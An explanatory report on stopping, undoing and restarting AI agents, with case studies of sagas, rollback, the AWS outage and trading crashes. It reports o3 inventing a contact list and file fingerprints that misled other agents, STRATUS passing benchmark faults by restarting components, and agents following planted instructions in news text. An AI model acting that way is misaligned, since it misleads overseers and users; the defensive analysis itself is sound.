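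Leaving control entirely to the teams doesn't work well either. Suppose the shop's 20 refunds an hour come from ten teams that average two each. Random variation is larger relative to such small numbers, so each team's breaker needs a threshold of about ten, five times the average, to limit false stops across the shop to one every three months. If a shared fault triples every team's refunds to six an hour, most teams stay below that threshold, but a central breaker set at 40 would trip after about 40 minutes. If instead one team's refunds jump from two to 12, the total rises only to 30. The central breaker won't trip, so that team's own breaker has to stop it.

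Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers at several levels, with hard limits on each agent and automatic responses across the shared infrastructure that escalate from slowing activity to pausing the whole system. The central service can have limited powers. For example, any team could stop its own agents without permission, while the central service could stop agents anywhere but could not restart a team's agents against that team's wishes. An attacker who took over the central service could then interrupt work but could not restart dangerous agents.

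Mixed designs also need a rule for when agents lose contact with the centre. The US agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitors that have failed or been tampered with. A full stop is safest for agents that can move money, while agents that only look up information could continue with read-only access.

None of these designs controls agents that someone else runs. Gulf News points out that a provider that can switch off its own service can't necessarily stop copies of the model that others run independently. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so regulators could cut off computing power. Axios reports that existing versions would need hardening against attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. The licence issuer would also become a single point of failure for many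 companies. For now, a company facing someone else's runaway agent can block its traffic and refuse its requests, but has to ask the agent's operator to stop it.

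## Undoing harm and resuming work

Stopping agents prevents further harm but leaves everything they have already done in place. How much of it staff can reverse depends on the action:

| Action | Group | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit to a file with saved versions | Erasable | Restore the earlier version | Nothing, unless someone has already used the edit |
| An $800 payment | Can only be offset | Refund it | Fees, and a few days without the money |
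| A customer list emailed to a stranger | Neither | Ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger may keep a copy |

Compensation is an action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive. Many outside effects can't literally be undone because, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, the agent doesn't own the systems that hold them.

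Whether an action can be undone may depend on timing or on someone else's rules. A deleted file is recoverable until the storage service empties its bin, and a stock exchange may cancel a mistaken trade if its rules allow it. Agents' tools rarely provide this information. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has labels for tools that only read data or that may destroy it. The labels don't directly state how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. A company should find out these four things before giving its agents a tool.

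### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and a rollback returns the system to that state. According to *Revisable by Design*, software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but a rollback can only partly restore the outside world.

Restoring only an agent's context can cause new harm. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, pays an invoice and crashes. After the rollback, its context has no record of the payment, so it pays again. *Always-On Agents* lists duplicated effects as a typical failure, along with reusing an approval that was already used up. The remedy is to log outside effects somewhere the rollback doesn't touch, and to check that log before repeating an action. *Can You Undo It?* describes ACRFence, a system that does this for irreversible effects.

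Rolling back one agent leaves others acting on what it told them. Suppose a research agent misreads a price of $400 as $40. It passes the figure to a purchasing agent, which orders ten units, and a budgeting agent then uses the order to forecast next year's costs. Restoring the research agent to its state before the mistake corrects only its own context. The supplier still has the order and the forecast is still wrong. If the budgeting agent later mentions the $40 price to the research agent, the error comes back.

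The company could instead restore all three agents to a checkpoint from the same moment, but this discards any good work they have done since, and it still doesn't cancel the order. A more precise method is to record which actions relied on which messages and repair only the affected actions. This gets difficult when agents work on the same data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted since. For example, if a second agent has correctly updated a customer's address since the first agent's bad edit, restoring the old record erases the new address too.

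### A purchase that fails at the last step

Databases have a standard method for undoing a job that stops halfway. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, credit it to Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, who published it in 1987 under the name "saga". A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step *T* with a compensation *C*. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

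*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁

Suppose a shop's agents sell 20 chairs for $800, and the last of four steps fails:

| Event | Chairs | Shop holds | Warehouse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: reserve the stock | Reserved | $0 | None |
| *T*₂: charge the buyer | Reserved | $800 | None |
| *T*₃: place the order | Reserved | $800 | Open |
| *T*₄: notify the carrier (fails) | Reserved | $800 | Open |
| *C*₃: cancel the order | Reserved | $800 | Cancelled |
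| *C*₂: refund the buyer | Reserved | $0 | Cancelled |
| *C*₁: release the stock | Free | $0 | Cancelled |

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps rely on earlier ones. If the refund came first, the warehouse could ship chairs that nobody had paid for. If the chairs were released first, the shop could sell them to someone else while the first order was still open.

The system should usually retry the failed step before undoing the rest, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses the same order. But the carrier may have received the notice even though its confirmation never arrived, in which case it would send a truck for a cancelled order. The system should therefore also send the carrier a cancellation, worded to have no effect if the notice never got through.

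If the payment service refunds $800 but its confirmation is lost, a second attempt brings the buyer's total refund to $1,600. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique number. When the service receives a number it has already processed, it returns the original result and pays nothing more. Ordinary code has to create this number and save it before the first attempt. If a language model writes a fresh request each time, or a rollback erases the number, the service treats the second attempt as a new refund.

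The refund can also fail outright, for example if the buyer has closed the account. Strictly following the reverse order would then keep 20 chairs off sale indefinitely. Since the warehouse order is already cancelled, the shop can safely release the chairs, record that it owes the buyer $800, and give the case to an employee. The purchase shouldn't count as undone until the buyer has the money.

Other agents can see a saga's unfinished states. While the order is open, a customer-service agent could read it and promise the buyer a delivery date. Locking all the records until the last step succeeded would prevent this, but it could block other agents for as long as the job took.

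### Why irreversible steps belong last

Suppose the chairs are made to order, so the shop also has to cut fabric that it can't reuse. If it cuts the fabric first, and each of the four other steps independently has a 2% chance of failing, the shop wastes fabric in

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

of purchases. If it cuts the fabric after everything else has succeeded, it never wastes any in this way.

When a job has two irreversible steps, only one can go last. If completing only one of them would do about the same harm whichever it was, the step more likely to fail should come first. For example, if one step fails 10% of the time and the other 1%, putting the less reliable step first leaves the job stuck between them in 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% of cases, compared with 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% in the opposite order.

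In *Cordon*, Chen (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's whole task. The agent's changes to local data stay reversible, and the software holds back outside effects, such as messages, until it has checked the combined result. Chen reports fewer irreversible failures, with modest delays and few extra approvals. The method can't hold back a step whose answer the agent needs to continue, such as a question to a supplier.

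### Tests of undo with language-model agents

SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of agents. It logs each operation's inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensation, and keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations. In the paper's travel example, when a flight booking fails, SagaLLM cancels the related hotel and train bookings.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared the system with four language models on planning problems. In one problem, a driver picked up two wedding guests at an airport and left at 12:50 pm. At 1 pm, an accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver set off for the airport at 1:05 pm, as though he had not already made the trip. A log of completed actions gives the planner the information it needs to avoid this mistake.

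Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though their results show that OpenAI's o1 also produced a plan that got everyone to the wedding on time. They report worked cases and qualitative ratings but no success rates. All the test problems were about scheduling, so the paper doesn't show how well the compensations work on real bookings.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, provide better evidence. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. Each attempted repair works like this:

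1. The system records the current state.
2. A repair agent runs up to 20 commands while no other agent can change anything.
3. The software scores how serious the fault now is, based on alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo program reverses them, starting with the most recent.

Repairs that STRATUS keeps don't worsen the fault's score, and undoing a repair restores the previous score. The score therefore can't be worse after any number of completed attempts than it was at the start. This proof requires the undo to be exact, so STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse. It also makes some irreversible commands reversible, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

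The guarantee doesn't apply during an attempt. In one example, a bad upgrade raises the score from 15 to 30 before the system reverses it. The other agents see 15 before and after, but customers get worse service in between. The score also doesn't count damage that doesn't trigger an alert.

Chen and colleagues tested what the undo mechanism contributed by removing it. These are the results with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems:

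| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first cleaned up after the failed attempt. The best competing agent solved six of the 13 problems. With so few problems and a 2024 model, the exact figures matter less than the gap between the last two rows. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took the shortcut of restarting the failed components, which made the artificial faults disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting that remains after the restart.

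Newer systems differ in how far they rely on a model during recovery. *POLAR* (2026) points out that SagaLLM relies on a language model to generate compensations, so a model that misinterprets an action could also generate the wrong compensation for it. POLAR instead checks whether a tool call is reversible before the call runs. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), agents plan the recovery of software services, but they can use only seven kinds of action, and a small program rejects any plan that exceeds its permitted scope or conflicts with another repair.

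Few of these mechanisms have a track record in everyday use. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and that only one study covers agent applications in production.

*Always-On Agents* also found no work that tested whether a system can reverse a tool's effects after the agent's authority has lapsed. This situation will be common because staff often stop an agent by revoking its credentials, which also stops it from refunding payments it made. The *Five-Plane* architecture addresses this by treating permission to take an action as permission to compensate for it. A separate recovery service could hold that permission. It should be able to refund only recorded payments, up to the original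 amount, or an attacker could use it to steal money.

### Repairing shared files and memory

An invented fact can be harder to undo than a purchase, because agents copy it into their notes. In the AI Village, for example, o3 invented a 93-person contact list while the agents were organising a public event. Four agents spent days looking for the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file for it after o3 told it to look the list up.

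AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how the error spread into new files. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but got the addresses of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that also included three venues. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline by the project's organisers, AI Digest, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. A language model wrote the timeline's summary, which warns that it may contain errors. One organiser told the agents that their sign-up form had not lost any responses. He thought that one of them had hallucinated the loss and that "you all recorded it to your memory."

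Repairing any one part of this would probably have failed. If someone had deleted the empty file, the agents' notes would still have mentioned a list, and the agents would have seen its absence as a loss to investigate. If someone had corrected only Opus's memory, the other three agents could have reintroduced the error in the group chat. Restoring every memory to a point before the invention would have removed the error, but it would also have erased real progress on the event and required knowing when the error first appeared.

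Records of origin make a narrower repair possible. If the empty file had been labeled with its origin, and every later note and file had listed its sources, staff could have followed those links and corrected each copy. *Always-On Agents* proposes the same links for outside effects, so that a single bad record leads to a limited list of payments and messages to repair.

When agents summarise their notes, they have to keep the origin of each claim. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next agent treats it as given. Replacing a false note is also safer than deleting it. A replacement such as "this list never existed, confirmed by the organisers" gives an agent a reason to reject the claim when it comes up again.

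The search took more than eight hours of every agent's time, according to AI Village's review of 2025. The organisers eventually removed o3 because it kept spreading invented information. They report that GPT-5.2 had not made up resources as o3 did, and they describe the project as proof that such failures can happen rather than a controlled experiment. Repair will still be necessary with better models, since an agent can also record false information if someone lies to it.

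### When automatic recovery stalls

Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 shows how recovery can go wrong in a much larger system. The components involved were conventional programs, not language-model agents, but several of them worked independently on shared records, as groups of agents do.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program wrote plans that listed the current addresses, and three copies of a second program applied them. The failure happened in this order:

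1. Copy A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Copy B applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. Copy A finally applied its plan, which was now badly out of date, and overwrote the newer one.
4. Copy B's clean-up deleted copy A's plan because it was so old. That plan was now the active one, so the service's main address record became empty.

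As in the two-agent budget example, the cause was the time that passed between the check and the action. The automation couldn't repair the damage because the deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no copy could apply a new plan. Engineers had to fix it by hand.

They restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the service that starts new virtual machines didn't return to normal for another eleven. Its physical servers have to renew a lease with a management program before they can accept new machines, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the database returned, the management program tried to renew them all and went into what AWS calls "congestive collapse". The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

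Suppose, for example, that 5,000 servers request a lease at the same moment, the program handles 100 requests a minute in order of arrival, and each request expires after ten minutes. The first 1,000 requests succeed. The other 4,000 expire and the servers send new ones, but the program spends the next 40 minutes on the expired requests. By the time it reaches the new ones, they have expired too, so no further server ever gets a lease. If the servers instead send their requests in groups of 500, one group every five minutes, all 5,000 have a lease within 50 minutes.

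Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted selected management machines, which cleared the queues. Leases were restored about an hour and a quarter later, but a backlog of network settings then delayed the new machines' connections. Automatic health checks tested machines before their settings had arrived, so the machines alternately failed and passed. The checks repeatedly took healthy equipment out of service until engineers switched off part of the automation.

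Restarting all of a company's agents at once could overload the services they share, because hundreds of agents would read their backlogs, call those services and retry whatever timed out. Their queued requests may also be out of date. For example, an employee may have issued a refund by hand while the agents were stopped.

### Conditions for resuming work

These cases and the earlier examples suggest what staff should confirm before agents start again:

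- Someone has fixed the cause or blocked it. AWS switched off its address automation worldwide and planned to correct the timing flaw before turning it back on. A restart that merely clears the symptoms may bring the failure back.
- Every outside effect is erased, offset, or on a list of unfinished repairs with a person responsible for it. The agents receive this list, so that they neither repeat completed actions nor plan as if they had never happened.
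- Shared files and every agent's memory contain the correction, including any summaries and files based on the original error.
- Old requests and approvals have expired. Agents read their current permissions and ask again for anything that still needs approval.
- The monitors, logs and stop mechanisms work, and staff have tested the compensations as well. AWS is adding tests of its lease recovery because its existing tests of the system at scale didn't prevent the collapse.
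- A named person has the authority to restart the agents and to stop them again.

The restart should be gradual. A company could begin with a few agents and low limits, check their completed work, and raise the limits as the backlog shrinks. Amazon's engineers started to relax their limits only once requests had stabilised, and took almost two and a half hours to finish.

Keeping the system stopped also has drawbacks, so parts of it can resume work before every repair is finished. In the chair example, agents could answer questions about stock as soon as the stock records were correct, and take new orders once the carrier's system was working. The unpaid $800 refund would stay with the employee handling it and needn't delay either task.

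## Controls for trading agents

Stock exchanges and brokers used automatic limits, halts and trade cancellations long before language models could trade. US regulators have published detailed accounts of two failures where such controls were missing, one across a whole market and one inside a single firm.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, such as "sell 300 shares at $100 or more". When someone takes the other side, the order becomes a trade and changes the firm's position, which is what it owns or owes. A firm that owns shares is "long" and loses money if the price falls. A firm that has sold borrowed shares is "short" and loses money if the price rises, because it has to buy the shares back.

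Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far. Suppose buyers offer to buy 500 shares at $100, 500 at $99 and 500 at $95. A sale of 500 shares goes through at $100, but a sale of 1,500 takes the price down to $95. If the first two groups of buyers withdraw, even a small sale takes the price down to $95.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast, according to the executive summary of the regulators' report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. In the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the crash happened roughly like this:

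1. At 2:32 pm, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the investor as Waddell & Reed Financial. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.
2. High-frequency trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.
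3. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied and then rose.
4. Meanwhile, many firms that normally offer to buy and sell individual shares had withdrawn, because the price moves had tripped their own safety thresholds. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their value moments earlier.

A volume target is a poor substitute for a price limit. Suppose a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts trade in a minute, it sells 1,800 in the next. If firms then trade the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has arrived.

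The order was only 1.3% of the contracts traded that day, so its size doesn't fully explain the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest by 2:51 while prices were rising. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". The firms that withdrew had good reason to protect themselves, but together they left sellers with almost no buyers.

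The sell program had no price limit, and the share market had no pause for individual stocks. The market-wide halt did not trigger because it required a 10% fall and prices stopped falling at about 9%. Afterwards, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades and introduced pauses for single stocks. In November 2010, the SEC also banned "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. SIFMA (2020) explains that some firms entered them to meet a duty to quote prices, without expecting to trade.

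### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million because of one faulty software installation.

In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The old function was meant to stop when a customer's order was complete, but it depended on a counter that Knight had moved in 2005 without retesting the function.

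When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders and didn't stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Several ordinary controls could have prevented or limited this:

| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A second person checks each installation | No such requirement |
| Alerts | 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, which staff generally didn't read |
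| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | None |
| An automatic position limit | A $2 million limit on the account, but nothing to block orders above it |
| Live monitoring | A screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy |
| A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | None |

Knight's most costly gap was the lack of an automatic limit. The firm accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million per second. At that average rate, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in under a second.

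Without a procedure to follow, staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule. The rule had been in force for a year, but in its review Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and had not considered what would happen if the router failed. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it traded on leftover test data, and it fixed only that problem.

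### The layers now in force

Markets now have several layers of control, because each one misses some failures:

| Layer | Who operates it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks (US Rule 15c3-5) | The broker | Block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates |
| Kill function (EU rules known as RTS 6) | The trading firm | Cancels any or all orders that haven't yet traded |
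| Price bands for single stocks | Exchanges | Stop trades too far from the recent average price |
| Market-wide halt | Exchanges | Pauses all share trading after a large fall in the S&P 500 |
| Cancellation of erroneous trades | Exchanges | Reverses trades at prices far from the market |

The capital limits in Rule 15c3-5 apply to each customer's total and to the broker's own total, so splitting a large order into many small ones doesn't avoid them. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

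For large US stocks, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. Before 3:25 pm, the whole market halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

Exchanges cancel trades reluctantly, because the other party may have acted in good faith. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares from a malfunctioning agent and then sells them to someone else. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, the firm owes shares it doesn't have. After the Knight failure, the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

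### Why a stopped firm is still exposed

A kill function cancels orders but leaves the firm's positions open. When Knight Capital stopped sending orders, it was long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

These positions nearly balance, so a general rise in the market would have had little net effect. If every stock rose 1%, Knight would gain $35 million on its long positions and lose $31.5 million on its short ones. The greater danger was that its own orders had distorted prices, by more than 10% in 37 stocks where it made up over half the trading. If prices moved back by 5% against both groups, Knight would lose 0.05 × $6.65 billion, or about $330 million.

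Closing a large position takes time and can move the price further. If a market trades two million shares an hour and a firm limits itself to a tenth of that volume, it needs five hours to sell a million shares. A trading firm therefore needs a mode besides "stopped" in which code outside the agents accepts only orders that make a position smaller, at controlled prices. A person should decide how fast to sell, since selling by volume alone contributed to the 2010 flash crash.

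### Fifteen trading agents without a hard stop

Designs for language-model trading agents mostly lack these protections. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, screened 127 papers and rated the 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail. Two reviewers scored each design on nine measures. Four concern its behaviour in a market crisis:

| Measure | Full credit | Partial credit | No credit |
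|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an approaching crash | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reacting quickly | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Limiting losses | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Recovering afterwards | 0 | 7 | 8 |

A design gets full credit for reacting quickly only if it can halt orders without waiting for a language model. None of the papers describes a way to do this. The most popular design, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision in its fastest configuration.

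The other five measures concern false news, injected instructions, misuse of tools, tampering with memory, and the harm a hijacked agent could do to others. The designs earned full credit in only nine of 75 ratings, each time because the design avoided the risk altogether, for example by never placing trades. No design both recorded where news came from and checked it against a second source.

"No credit" means only that a paper doesn't describe a control; a company using the design may still have added one. Individual scores are also uncertain, since a separate assessment by language models disagreed with 53% of the reviewers' judgments. The lack of a hard stop is a firmer finding because it takes less judgment to establish.

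Wang and Saxena also audited the seven designs with released code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 examined each release three times, a program searched for key functions, and a separate reading settled disagreements between the runs. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes. Two releases ran model-written code directly on the user's computer, so an instruction hidden in a news story could run there.

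None of the releases could place real orders either, so the missing limits are less surprising in research code. The danger arises when someone connects the code to a brokerage account. A US broker would still apply its pre-trade checks, but those wouldn't normally block a customer's agent from selling 300 shares the customer owns, a sale that becomes a problem only when hundreds of other agents make it at the same time.

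### How three models react to false news

To study such sales, Wang and Saxena first gave three 2026 models 324 trading decisions each. The model held 300 shares and saw recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounts. They also replayed four real hoaxes. These are the shares of decisions in which each model sold:

| News | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
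|---|---|---|---|
| Invented investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake Emulex press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet (2013) | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake Pentagon explosion (2023) | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the invented report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Luna usually held its shares after the Associated Press and Pentagon stories, and its stated reason was that the stories needed confirmation.

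Tests on famous hoaxes can be misleading because a model may remember the event. The tweet in the table uses "the President" in place of the original name, Barack Obama. When Wang and Saxena restored the name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax.

The models also differed when prices fell without any news. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money, while Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

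### Why a few hundred agents can cause a crash

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other simulated traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below $100.

Those buyers largely determine how far the price falls. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means 200 a second, so the price should fall until the buyers take 200 a second:

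200 / 80 = $2.50

The simulation gave a fall of 2.6%. Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares in total, but a fake headline makes nearly all of them sell within four minutes. The same calculation gives a fall of just under 6%, but the simulated fall was 9.6%. The difference is probably because each agent sells everything in a single order, so several large orders sometimes arrive together.

With DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders prevented the crash with 200 agents, but not with 400.

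The agents could also worsen an existing fall without any false news. When Wang and Saxena simulated a sell-off about the size of the 2010 crash, the price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When the agents made decisions faster, once every minute, the price fell 35.9% because they sold sooner.

### Adding a fast path and hard limits

The simulation tested three controls, all outside the model:

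- **A fast path** freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute.
- **Hard limits** cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%.
- **Source checks** prevent an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

These are the average largest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Controls | Fake headline | Ordinary large sale | 2010-sized crash |
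|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source checks only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Source checks had no effect when agents reacted to prices instead of news. The four real hoaxes would also have been hard to catch with source checks, because they came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

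The form of the loss limit mattered greatly. A traditional stop-loss sells the position once the loss reaches a set level. With a 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each agent's sale pushed others past their own limits. The hard limit in the table stops the agent from trading but lets it keep its shares. An individual investor may still prefer a stop-loss, since it caps the loss if nobody else sells, so a broker or exchange has more reason than any one customer to insist on the safer hard limit.

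The fast path also interrupts some normal trading. With 400 agents, it triggered 0.6 times per calm hour for DeepSeek and 2.4 times for Gemini, whose purchases moved the price more. A less sensitive threshold reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5.

The exchanges' single-stock pause never triggered in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed 5% below the average long enough to trigger the pause. In the 2010-sized crash, the pause triggered about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

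### When better models make a riskier market

Training agents to trade more accurately may not solve this. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned that more capable models make more similar decisions.

The study gave seven models 64 market situations and measured how much each bought or sold. Part of each order was a correction, such as buying a share that was too cheap. Ross and colleagues removed that part and compared what was left. Let σ² be the variance of this remainder for one model and ρ its average correlation between models. With *N* models, the variance of the average remainder is

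(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Ten models would therefore have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent, and even a thousand models wouldn't reduce it below 0.010.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, but it did not differ significantly between pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies. Using several suppliers may therefore protect less than it seems to. However, the study compared only 21 pairs from seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the results aren't independent and the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

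Trading agents that behave alike can help a market when the information they share is correct. Ross and colleagues tested this by filling a simulated market with copies of one model and traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The more model-based traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value.

Their measure of how strongly a model reacts to mispricing, λ, is the number of extra shares it orders for each dollar between the price and the true value. If the price moves by δ times the average order, the gap *G* after one round of trading is

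(1 − δλ)*G*

With δ = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, each round closes 30% of the gap. A stronger reaction closes it faster until δλ reaches 1. Beyond that the price overshoots, and above 2 the gap grows every round. In the experiment, the models that reacted more strongly did better:

| Model | Reaction to mispricing (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
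| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The same tendency to agree became harmful when every agent read false commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the displayed value is $120, which is correct, and the price is $100. An agent that believes the displayed value is 25% too high will estimate the real value at $96, so it will sell when it should buy.

With neutral commentary, every order moved the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. When all the traders were models, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as when all the traders were random.

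This doesn't establish that capability itself caused the damage. The market tests used only three model families, and the false-commentary test ran each setting three times. The commentary also instructed agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions planted in their data. A system that keeps outside text separate from instructions might do better.

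### How far the simulations predict real markets

The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends heavily on assumptions. When Wang and Saxena doubled the number of buyers who respond to low prices, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, although 400 still did. Real agents don't all decide every four minutes, and when each simulated agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%.

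Other assumptions may make the simulated market safer than a real one. Its buyers always respond to a low price, whereas many firms withdrew from the market during the 2010 flash crash. Both studies also simulate a single stock, so selling can't spread from one market to another as it did that day.

Developers often judge a trading agent by testing it on past prices. These tests can't show how the agent's orders would affect the market, or what would happen if thousands of people used the same strategy, because the recorded prices don't respond to the orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies of trading agents reported how they handled transaction costs. A strategy that looks profitable in a test on past prices may lose money in practice.

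The basic mechanism has a real precedent. In 2013, a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account briefly erased $136 billion of market value, partly because automated systems traded on one unverified headline. The simulations are more useful for comparing controls than for predicting when a crash will happen. An exchange or large broker could repeat them with its own data on market depth and on how its customers' agents behave.

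### Do halts calm selling or hasten it?

A pause gives traders time to check news and buyers time to arrive. The best-known example in favour of pauses is the five-second pause in futures trading in 2010. The market recovered afterwards, but a single case doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

The main objection to trading halts is that traders may rush to sell before a halt stops them, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a model in which investors who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their holdings as a halt gets closer, which makes the halt more likely.

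China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within about a minute of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, but the two thresholds were so close together that sellers had good reason to sell quickly before the market closed.

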